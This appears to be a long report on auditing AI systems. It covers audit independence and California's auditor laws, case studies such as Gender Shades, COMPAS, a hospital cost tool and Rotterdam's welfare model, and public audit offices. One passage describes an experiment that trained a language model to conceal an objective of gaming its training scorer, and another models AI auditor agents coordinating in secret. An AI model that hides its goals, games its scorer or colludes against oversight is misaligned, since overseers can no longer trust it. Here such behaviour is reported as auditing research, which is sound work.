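A government can avoid auditors who depend on their clients by having its own staff do the audits. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes to see when governments do this. Eight are American and cover aircraft safety, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth covers large online platforms in the EU.

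Public bodies tend to take a larger part in auditing when outsiders could suffer serious harm, when the risks are poorly understood, when a company's claims are expensive to verify and when the audit involves sensitive information. They also do more in industries with only a few large companies, since there are fewer audits to do.

| Regime | Who collects the evidence | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
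| Aircraft safety | Public bodies, to a large extent | Public bodies, to a large extent |
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | Public bodies and the plant's own staff | Public bodies |
| Radio devices | Private auditors | Private auditors, under public oversight |
| Company accounts | Mostly private auditors | Mostly private auditors |

Public auditing takes a lot of staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that the US has about 1,800 full-time public employees auditing aviation and fewer than 30 auditing radio devices. Too many kinds of radio device reach the market for a public body to examine each one.

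The comparison describes who audits in nine regimes but does not measure whether any of them works. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that political history can also explain why a country has public inspectors in one industry and private ones in another. Some of their scores are rough or inconsistent. For example, they explain private auditing of radio devices partly by the low sensitivity of the information, but rate it as highly sensitive in their appendix.

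For the most advanced AI models, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies, or experts they appoint, run the tests that concern critical risks and need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could audit company governance and most security practices, and run standard black-box tests. Stein and colleagues would let companies choose their own auditors only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised. For the benefits tool, this rule would count against letting the agency choose its own audit firm, because no standard test for wrongful flags exists.

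### California's register of auditors

California chose private auditors with some public supervision. Its two laws on AI auditing date from 9 September 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a news organisation's copy of the first law and its earlier drafts, shows how the rules on conflicts of interest changed before the bill became law.

The state's Government Operations Agency must open the register by 1 January 2029. To register, an auditor gives its contact details, any accreditations it holds, the California laws it audits against, and a written procedure that names the standards it uses. The law requires no examination or minimum qualification for registration, and the agency must state that an entry is not an endorsement. Audit teams must still have the skills for each audit.

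A registered auditor may not:

- take on an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie to the auditee that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence;
- audit a system or process that it substantially designed, built or ran for the auditee;
- assign a person who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the auditee with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

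Individual auditors also may not seek or accept a job with the auditee while working on the audit. An earlier draft also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit ended. The final text dropped that bar, so an auditor could start discussing a job with the company within days of signing a favourable report. It kept the 12-month rule about past employment but narrowed it. The rule originally covered any auditor whom the auditee had employed, and now covers only people with material responsibility for what the audit examines.

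The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and report contents if they follow California's accountancy law and their profession's code of conduct and attestation standards, and if the report covers the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the AI audit law, the state's Board of Accountancy investigates. For other auditors, the agency can investigate complaints itself and remove offenders from the register, after giving them a chance to correct the violation or contest the decision.

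This arrangement spares accounting firms from having to follow two overlapping sets of rules, and their profession has long experience with conflicts of interest. But the accountants' code is not specific to AI, and two firms auditing the same hiring tool could answer to different authorities.

### California's independent verification organisations

The second law, SB 813, gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The criteria must cover technical staff, conflicts of interest and freedom from the auditee's control. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

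An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The IVO must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence.

No company has to hire an IVO to develop or use AI in California. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant but does not settle the case.

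Earlier drafts offered companies much more. Under the first version on AI, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI systems, and a developer could have defeated a claim for injury or property damage by showing that its system was certified. The next version weakened this affirmative defence to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would have assumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators later dropped both ideas, along with the Attorney General's role.

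A draft from June 2026 would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and one for systems that go well beyond it. The final law has neither the commission nor the two sets of standards.

### The arguments over SB 813

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, technology trade associations opposed the bill. AI safety groups supported it, and Fathom, a policy organisation, sponsored it.

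The main business objections to such schemes are cost and the lack of mature standards, both of which companies and trade groups raised with NTIA. State designation could add to the problem if the agency favours certain tests before anyone knows which ones predict harm, because companies may then pay for those tests and customers may trust them too much.

The bill's author, Senator McNerney, replied that independent experts and academics could adapt standards as the technology changes. The final text also addresses some concerns about cost. Companies can decline to take part, and where practicable the agency must build on existing audit standards and let companies reuse reports they prepared for similar requirements.

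Because of these concessions, a company with a dangerous product can decline certification. Protection from lawsuits would have given companies a strong reason to volunteer, but it would also have made it harder for people to recover damages when a certified system injured them through a fault the auditor had missed. Under the final law, a company gains only a piece of evidence that may help it in court.

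Demand for audits is also uncertain. The committee noted in July 2026 that California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent AI audits. Illinois, by contrast, has made audits mandatory for large frontier developers. Virginia is at an earlier stage, and its bill HB 797 provides for a study of licensing. A licence would normally be stricter than an entry in California's register because applicants must meet a standard.

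Neither California law changes who selects and pays the auditor. California did not fully adopt any of Gujarat's four changes. It has no random assignment, central fund, routine rechecks or bonus for accuracy. The ban on result-based fees stops a company from paying extra for a pass, but the company can still hire a different auditor next year. Gujarat's old system also certified auditors and threatened to revoke their certification, but they misreported anyway. California's rules may work better if the agency investigates complaints vigorously, but the Gujarat evidence gives little reason to expect rules alone to be enough.

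Compulsory audits would not necessarily solve this either. The committee describes a framework from the AI developer Anthropic, published in June 2026, that would require developers to be assessed by an evaluator with no financial interest in them, but the developer would still hire the evaluator. Stein and colleagues suggest appointing auditors from a pool according to their expertise, which would be closer to the Gujarat model.

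### Grading independence from 0 to 3

Conflict-of-interest rules, including those in ISO/IEC 42006, do not cover shared AI components or altered evidence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* therefore proposes three separate grades for every audit of an AI agent, a system that plans and acts with limited supervision.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What auditor and auditee share | Who could alter the evidence undetected |
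|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, tools and hosting | Anyone, including the system itself |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different model version | The operator or the provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, by inventing records before they are sealed |
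| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component, and separate routes to the data | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

The whole audit receives the lowest of the three grades. A regulator's own auditor would score 0 if it used the auditee's model to read the auditee's unverified account of itself. If the auditee won't disclose which components it uses, the grade for shared components cannot exceed 1.

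On this scale, the Gujarat reform raised control of the auditor from 2 to 3, while an IVO hired by the company it assesses would stay at 2. Under the proposal, a conventional audit is enough for a tool that only scores applications for a human to decide on, but the quality of the evidence still matters. If the benefits agency's staff can edit the logs without leaving a trace, the evidence rates only 1, however independent the audit firm is.

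The argument for using the lowest grade is that someone who wants an undeserved pass needs only one weak point. An auditor controlled by the company can approve a system despite its faults, and even an honest auditor can't find a fault that someone has deleted from the records. The method's weakness is that a 1 for control and a 1 for evidence produce the same result but don't represent the same amount of risk. The proposal acknowledges this and recommends that auditors publish all three grades.

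### Two reviewers who miss the same faults

The case for separate components rests on a formula. Suppose reviewer A misses a fault with probability *a* and reviewer B with probability *b*. The correlation between their misses, *ρ*, is 0 if one reviewer's miss tells you nothing about the other's. The chance that both miss the fault is:

P(both miss) = *ab* + *ρ* √[*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*)]

The first term is the chance that independent reviewers both miss it. The second adds the misses they have in common. If each reviewer misses 20% of faults, the calculation runs as follows:

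1. With independent errors, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4% of faults.
2. The square root is √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.16.
3. At a correlation of 0.5, the second term is 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08, so both miss 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, or 12%.

Out of 100 faults, the first reviewer misses 20. An independent second reviewer catches 16 of those, but one whose misses are correlated with the first reviewer's catches only 8. If the correlation is 1, the second reviewer catches none of them.

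Adding more reviewers of the same kind has limited benefit. Under a related formula, *n* reviewers are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent opinions, where *ρ* is the correlation between reviewers. At a correlation of 0.5, the result stays below two however many reviewers are added. The paper cites a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were rating AI outputs, though, and auditors might behave differently.

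Using different components doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In an experiment by the software researchers Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program, written separately to the same specification, failed together far more often than they would have by chance. One reason is that some problems are hard for everyone, including human auditors.

### Where the figure of 5.9% comes from

The proposal considers a company whose internal audit team uses one AI agent to check another. Both agents run on the same model family, and the team relies on logs from the provider. The proposal estimates that such an audit would find and report 5.9% of missed faults.

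This figure comes from a model, and nobody has measured it in a real audit. The model assumes that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a cause the two agents share, so the second agent catches 9.9% of the faults the first one missed. It also assumes that the internal team reports 60% of what the second agent finds, which is 5.9% of the faults the first agent missed. Other plausible assumptions give results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

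The figure also applies to only two of the four kinds of fault in the model. For the other two, altered logs and secret coordination between the agents, the result is zero, because in the model nobody can detect them without tamper-evident records. The figure leaves out faults that the human team would find by its own testing, so it probably understates what a competent internal audit would achieve. It also does not account for false alarms, so an auditor that flagged everything would score very well.

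In the same model, an outside firm that uses the auditee's model family catches 8.9% of the kinds of fault it handles worst, even with tamper-evident records. An internal team with different technology and secure records catches 51.6%. The size of this gap depends on the assumed values. Under a less generous assumption about its technology, the internal team catches only 30.6%. Researchers could replace the assumptions with measurements by planting known faults in a system and counting how many each kind of auditor reports.

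## Tests of deployed systems from outside and inside

In a 2025 experiment described below, researchers planted a fault in an AI system to see which auditors would find it. Such experiments are rare, and most evidence on what auditors can find comes from people who examined real products. Four studies from 2016 to 2019 established designs that auditors still use, though the numbers in those studies describe old versions of the systems.

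### Face analysis: three companies, then five

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photo whether a person is a man or a woman. The companies sold these products as online services, so the researchers could submit photos like any other customer.

The existing photo collections were poorly suited to a test because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type, and the researchers compared error rates in four groups.

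| Company | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A company could have advertised only the first column. To check whether lower-quality photos from the African parliaments explained the pattern, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only the South African photos, which were of consistent quality and showed people of many skin types. Error rates were still highest for darker-skinned women, from 24% to 36%. The researchers couldn't establish the cause because none of the companies disclosed its training data.

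The companies received the results in December 2017, about two months before the public did, and all three released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test with the same photos in August 2018. The gap between the worst and best groups had fallen from 21 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 34 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34 to 17 at IBM. The paper also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, and found gaps of 31 and 22.5 points.

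This is some of the best evidence that publishing an audit with company names can change products. It isn't conclusive, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017 and they may have improved too. The companies that improved may have done so only on photos like those in the audit.

IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, while the researchers counted every answer.

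### COMPAS and its maker's reply

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how journalists tested it in 2016 without seeing the software. They used a public records request to get the scores that officials in Broward County, Florida, had given defendants in 2013 and 2014. They matched those scores to court and jail records by name and date of birth. The journalists counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". They had two full years of records for 7,214 people.

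| Outcome and score | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |

Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a higher score. Among those who reoffended, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

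Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. Both sides had calculated correctly from the same data, but Northpointe argued that a fair score should predict reoffending equally well for both groups. COMPAS did well by that measure, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a higher score reoffended.

### Why two fairness measures can conflict

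The conflict arises when the groups have different base rates, meaning that a larger share of one group reoffends. Here are invented counts for a tool that predicts equally well in two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high-risk and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Rated high-risk and don't reoffend | 200 | 80 |
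| Share of high-risk ratings that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Share of reoffenders the tool misses | 40% | 40% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated high-risk | 40% (200 of 500) | 10% (80 of 800) |

People rated high-risk are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. But people in group A who would never reoffend are four times as likely to be rated high-risk as their counterparts in the other group, which is the kind of harm ProPublica measured.

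A formula shows why better engineering can't remove the conflict. Let *p* be the base rate, *v* the share of high-risk ratings that are correct, and *m* the share of reoffenders the tool misses. Then:

share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated high-risk = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

For group A this gives 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 40%, and for group B 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 10%. If *v* and *m* are equal across groups and *p* differs, the rate of wrongful ratings must differ too, unless every high-risk rating is correct. The maker could raise the threshold for group A until only 10% of its non-reoffenders were rated high-risk, but the tool would then miss more of that group's reoffenders, and a high-risk rating would probably no longer mean the same thing in both groups.

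In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had been as predictive for white defendants as for Black defendants, and had missed the same share of reoffenders, it would still have wrongly rated about 27% of white non-reoffenders as higher risk, compared with 45% of Black non-reoffenders. The difference in reoffending rates therefore accounts for most of the gap in wrong ratings that ProPublica found.

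Those base rates are uncertain. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica had built its two-year sample, which left too many reoffenders in the data and inflated the base rates. The mistake doesn't affect the 45% and 23%, because ProPublica calculated those only among people who had not reoffended. The base rates also depend on arrest records, so if police arrest Black residents more often for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing.

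Northpointe's defence would not apply to the hypothetical benefits tool from earlier sections, because the tool's flags were also less accurate for claimants born abroad. Investigators found fraud in 10% of flagged claims from people born abroad and in 18% of other flagged claims.

### An algorithm that was fair on cost and biased on health

An auditor also has to decide which outcome the tool should predict. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial tool that helped a large US hospital choose patients for a programme of extra care. The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile. The researchers had the scores, the data behind them and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. They also knew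 what the tool's maker had trained it to predict, which outsiders rarely learn.

The tool did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, those costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. An auditor who tested how well the tool predicted costs would have passed it.

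When Obermeyer and colleagues compared health instead, they found that Black patients at the cutoff for automatic identification had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had more trouble getting care. The tool therefore rated them as healthier than they were. In a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, the share of Black patients in the group selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

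Doctors did little to correct this. Among the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the maker, which repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Together they tried a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. Under the original version, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The new version reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. An outside auditor with only the scores and patients' medical records could have found that Black patients were sicker at the same scores, but would have had to guess that the choice of cost as the target was responsible.

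### Criteria before results

All of these results depended on choices that somebody could have changed after seeing the numbers. IBM's error rate depended on which answers counted. Whether COMPAS looked fair depended on the measure used, and for the health tool it depended on the outcome. ProPublica's results also depended on the score threshold. It found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to get a medium or high score, but three times as likely to get a high score.

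An auditor should therefore write down the following before opening the data:

- the outcome that counts as a correct prediction, and how well the records measure it;
- the groups to compare, including combinations such as darker-skinned women;
- the threshold that turns a score into a decision, and what happens to uncertain answers;
- the fairness measure, the largest acceptable difference, and the reason for preferring that measure.

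The last choice is partly political. Someone most worried about innocent people in custody will want equal rates of wrongful ratings. A judge who has to interpret a score may care more that a 7 means the same risk for everyone. Statistics can show the drawbacks of each choice, but legislators and regulators have a better claim to make it than an audit firm does. The auditor can still report other measures afterwards, provided it identifies the one chosen in advance.

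### Rotterdam: inside a welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking benefit rules. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year. Some had to hand over bank statements, and investigators searched the homes of others.

Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years trying to get access to a government AI system. They sent records requests to governments across Europe, and only Rotterdam gave them the model itself. According to *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, 2023), the city handed over the source code, a list of 315 input variables and eventually the model file. It refused to release the training data on privacy grounds, but later disclosed it by accident in the code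 of a file of charts.

The journalists ran the model on their own computers, so they could change one characteristic at a time. They made two copies of the data, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and scored both. People were 1.25 times as likely to land in the high-risk group when recorded as female. Using the same method, the journalists found that people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be in that group as people with good Dutch. When they combined several traits, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to face investigation.

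Comparing the scores of real men and women could have hidden the effect of gender. In an artificial population that the journalists built to resemble the training data, the model flagged men slightly more often than women, yet changing a person's gender from male to female raised the score. Other traits more common among men had masked the penalty for being a woman.

Inside access also let the journalists look for causes. Age affected the score more than any other variable, and younger people scored higher. But the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The journalists also found a script in the code for checking whether the model flagged some groups too often, which Rotterdam confirmed it had not used. The city accepted the journalists' main findings and said it had suspended the model after other internal tests found bias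 that it couldn't remove.

Rotterdam withheld the labels that recorded who had committed fraud, so Braun and colleagues could not calculate how often the model wrongly flagged people in each group. In its earlier audit, ProPublica had the outcomes but not the model. An auditor with full legal access to the Rotterdam system could have used both the model and the outcomes.

### What more access adds

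The Rotterdam case supports Casper and colleagues' argument against relying on black-box access. They also point out that an outsider can't test a product's parts separately. For example, if a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, an outsider can't tell whether the model has learned to refuse or a separate filter blocked the request. If it was the filter, a customer who uses the model without it gets no protection. Auditors with white-box access can also compute which small changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, or retrain a copy of the model to see whether it has abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal.

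Companies worry that such access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they want through an interface that prevents them from copying the parameters.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes a good case for keeping black-box tests as well. They don't depend on how a system works, so auditors can apply the same test to competing products, as Raji and Buolamwini did with five companies. The paper goes too far in saying that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, because a system may behave differently under test than in ordinary use.

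*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) provides the most direct comparison of access levels. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective that it would not disclose. The objective was to get high scores from the automated scorer used in training, including by catering to odd preferences that the model attributed to the scorer, such as chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

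Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the fourth might have failed for other reasons, such as skill or luck. The task also unusually favoured teams with access to the data, because the researchers had planted documents in it about the scorer's supposed preferences. A fault that arose by accident may leave no such evidence. Even so, the experiment measured what auditors found when there was a known fault to find, which ordinary audits can't do.

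### Recent tests of hiring tools

Most current outside audits of language models in hiring use a design from labour economics. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces it to a 2004 study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered real job advertisements with invented applications. The applications were matched on qualifications but carried distinctively white or Black names, so a difference in replies pointed to discrimination. AI auditors give such applications to the software instead of to employers.

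*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applied the design to 14 widely used language models. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. They used 6,007 real US job postings and gave every model 24,024 pairs of applications that differed by race and 48,048 that differed by gender.

The only model from 2023 favoured white candidates by 2.12 percentage points, or about 21 extra phone interviews per 1,000 applications. Newer models tended to show the opposite bias. The researchers found the same reversal between older and newer models from the same developers, which makes it less likely to be an accident of the test.

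An employer that tested its tool in 2023 could therefore have a report showing the opposite bias from the one the tool has now. The result also supports writing criteria that limit differences in both directions, because an auditor who checked only for bias against Black applicants would have passed a model that had started to disadvantage white applicants.

The test covers models, but employers buy products that use models as one component. A hiring product may extract details from a résumé, rank the candidates with a model from another company and show a recruiter only the top ten. A small difference in the model's answers could grow in the ranking or disappear when the recruiter ignores the ranking. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) addresses this problem, which also makes it harder to decide which company has to fix a fault.

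An employer can act more easily on "21 fewer interviews per 1,000" than on a statement that a difference is statistically significant. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reanalyses a 2024 experiment by Wilson and Caliskan, who added 80 names to real résumés to signal Black and white men and women with equal qualifications. The paper aims to present the experiment's data in terms that people outside research can use, including how severe the consequences are.

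### Recent tests of public-service tools

Auditors of AI in public services have concentrated on whether its answers are right. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, put tens of thousands of questions about public services to leading language models. According to *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), the institute found that answers were inconsistent and sometimes inaccurate, and that models often failed to indicate what they didn't know. A confident wrong answer about a benefit deadline can cause harm that an admission of uncertainty would have prevented.

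A government can also test AI models before it buys them. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) describes a project for the City of Amsterdam and other Dutch public bodies that compares more than 30 models on quality, bias and efficiency in Dutch. This is second-party work. The project presents its results for officials without technical training. A city can use them to rule out weak models, but it would still have to test the finished service with its own documents and residents' questions.

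Auditors may need to repeat a test for each language and each way of accessing the same chatbot. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) does this to study how chatbots moderate questions about elections. A Dutch city whose residents also write in Turkish or Arabic would learn little from a test in Dutch about the chatbot's answers in those languages.

### Choosing a design

The right test design depends on the question and on what the auditor can access. A test that finds no bias is weaker evidence than one that finds it, because every test covers only the groups, inputs and version the auditor chose.

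| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases with known answers, as in the face-analysis studies | Error rates for each group, and differences between competing products | Why the errors occur, or what customers do with the output |
| Real scores matched with later outcomes, as with COMPAS and the health tool | Who bore the errors in actual use | Outcomes that nobody recorded, such as crimes without an arrest |
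| Matched pairs, as in the résumé tests | Whether a name alone changes the answer | Whether the tool picks good candidates, or whom the employer finally hires |
| Changing inputs to the real model, as in Rotterdam | Which characteristics raise a person's score | Whether the higher score is accurate, unless outcomes are available too |
| Searching parameters and training data, as in the hidden-objective experiment | Likely causes, and behaviour that ordinary questions miss | That no other fault exists, or how people use the system at work |

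## Audits carried out by public bodies

Public audit offices examine how government spends money and performs, and they are independent of the ministries they audit. Several have examined government AI since 2021. They usually have more legal access than outside investigators. Rotterdam, for example, gave journalists its welfare-fraud model but not the records of who had committed fraud, while an audit office would usually have a legal right to both. The UK's data protection regulator has also audited AI that private companies sell.

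### How a public audit office works

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies on behalf of Congress. From April 2024 to March 2026 it examined how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, manages AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out what the auditors did, and audit offices elsewhere follow similar steps:

1. Two members of the House of Representatives asked for the audit. Audit offices can also choose subjects themselves.
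2. GAO took its criteria from federal law, government-wide guidance, the IRS's own AI policy and a framework for AI that GAO had written.
3. It obtained the IRS's internal list of AI systems, including those too sensitive to publish, and interviewed officials.
4. It sent a draft to the IRS, which replied to each recommendation and supplied technical corrections.
5. It published the report and addressed it to the members who had requested it.
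6. It follows up, and lists a recommendation as open until it has confirmed what the agency did.

A government agency neither chooses nor pays the audit office that examines it, so the main conflict of interest behind the false pollution reports in Gujarat doesn't arise. But an audit office usually can't order an agency to change anything. It relies on legislators to press for changes, because they control the agency's budget and can question its managers in public.

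### Nine algorithms in the Dutch government

The Netherlands Court of Audit began by writing its own criteria, because the Dutch government had no common list of basic requirements for algorithms. It published an audit framework in *Understanding algorithms* (2021), after consulting many of the organisations it would later audit. According to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an article in the journal of the world's public audit offices, the Court also tested whether the framework was useful in practice. Most of the algorithms in the next audit failed the criteria, which suggests that consulting future auditees had not made them too easy.

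For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit picked nine algorithms in use at nine organisations. It looked for algorithms with large effects on citizens and businesses and a high risk of misuse, and for a mixture of policy areas and types of algorithm. The Court found that three met all the basic requirements and six did not.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
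|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Decides whether an applicant is medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Met all requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks whether benefit payments are regular | Met all requirements |
| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Failed: no check for bias |
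| Identity data office | Checks the quality of passport photos | Failed: office couldn't verify the results itself |
| Migration directorate | Checks whether a foreigner is already registered | Failed: no agreement with the supplier on who was responsible for what |
| Enterprise agency | Decides on COVID-19 support for businesses | Failed: weak IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax administration | Awards housing benefit | Failed: weak IT controls |
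| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Failed: weak IT controls |

The most common fault, found in six of the nine organisations, was not knowing which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Someone could therefore have changed or leaked the data without authorisation. None of the outside tests in the previous section could have found this fault, because it doesn't show in a system's outputs.

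The Court deliberately chose risky systems, so the result doesn't mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail. The Court also found that the police did not check their forecasts for bias, which leaves open whether the forecasts were biased.

The police system divided each area into squares of 125 by 125 metres, according to *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, an entry in the government's public Algorithm Register. For each square, it counted recent crimes of a given type and known suspects living nearby, and a statistical model used the counts to estimate the probability of another crime. There was good reason to check the system because both counts came from police records, so heavier patrols in a neighbourhood could raise its forecast and send officers back there.

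The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the faults. In a summary of the audit, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Court called the replies of the police and the migration service particularly worrying because they seemed to conflict with that promise. The police later carried out, or at least published in the register, a human rights impact assessment of the system, with a yearly review of the risks. They began phasing the system out on 1 December 2025, three and a half years after the audit. According to the register, they did so because of one of their own evaluations, so it is unclear how much the Court's findings contributed.

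The Court also warned that withdrawing an algorithm can carry risks. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

### From nine algorithms to 433 AI systems

Two years later the Court asked 70 central government organisations to list their AI systems, and interviewed 11 of them in depth, as slides by the Netherlands Court of Audit (2024) explain. The organisations reported 433 systems that they were using, testing or had stopped using. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) gives the main results:

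- For more than half of the systems, the organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks.
- For 35% of the systems in use, nobody knew whether they met expectations, in some cases because nobody had set a goal.
- Only 5% of the systems appeared in the public Algorithm Register.
- Organisations classed most systems as "minimal risk", and the Court pointed out that they have an incentive to do so.

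An organisation that classifies its own system as low-risk avoids the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

About two-thirds of the systems mainly support internal work, such as turning speech into text, and do not directly affect citizens, so a missing risk assessment is less alarming for them than for the rest. The figures are based on what the organisations told the Court, which did not test the 433 systems.

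### An inspection that found swapped formulas

Dutch justice inspectors examined how a particular tool worked and found more serious problems. Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) describes their report on the probation service, which used algorithms in about 44,000 cases a year to estimate whether someone would reoffend. Judges used reports based on these estimates when deciding on sentences and early release. The inquiry was part of a wider review of government algorithms that followed scandals over childcare benefits and student loans.

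The inspectors found that one algorithm, OxRec, had applied the wrong formulas since 2018 because those for convicted people and suspects had been swapped. The tool also handled drug use incorrectly, left out serious psychological problems and relied on old data about prisoners in Sweden. In most cases it underestimated the risk of reoffending. The probation service stopped using the systems. Its director said she could not rule out that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely.

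An outsider who saw only the scores might never have noticed the swap, since a wrong formula still produces plausible numbers. Anyone with access to the formulas could easily recognise the error, but they had to check. Researchers had warned the ministry about OxRec's use of postcodes in 2020, and the swapped formulas stayed in place for about six more years.

### New York City, 2023 to 2026

The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audits state agencies and the city. His first audit of the city's AI covered four agencies from January 2019 to November 2022: children's services, the police, education and buildings. City & State's *State comptroller* reports that none of them had a formal policy for tracking the purposes or results of their AI tools.

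The auditors found different gaps at each agency. The police said a federal institute had evaluated their facial recognition tool, but the auditors found no evidence that the police had read the evaluation or decided how accurate the tool needed to be. The buildings department said it used no AI and did not consider itself responsible for AI used by the inspectors it approves to examine façades. Children's services did better. It kept detailed records and took steps against bias in a model that selects investigations for extra review.

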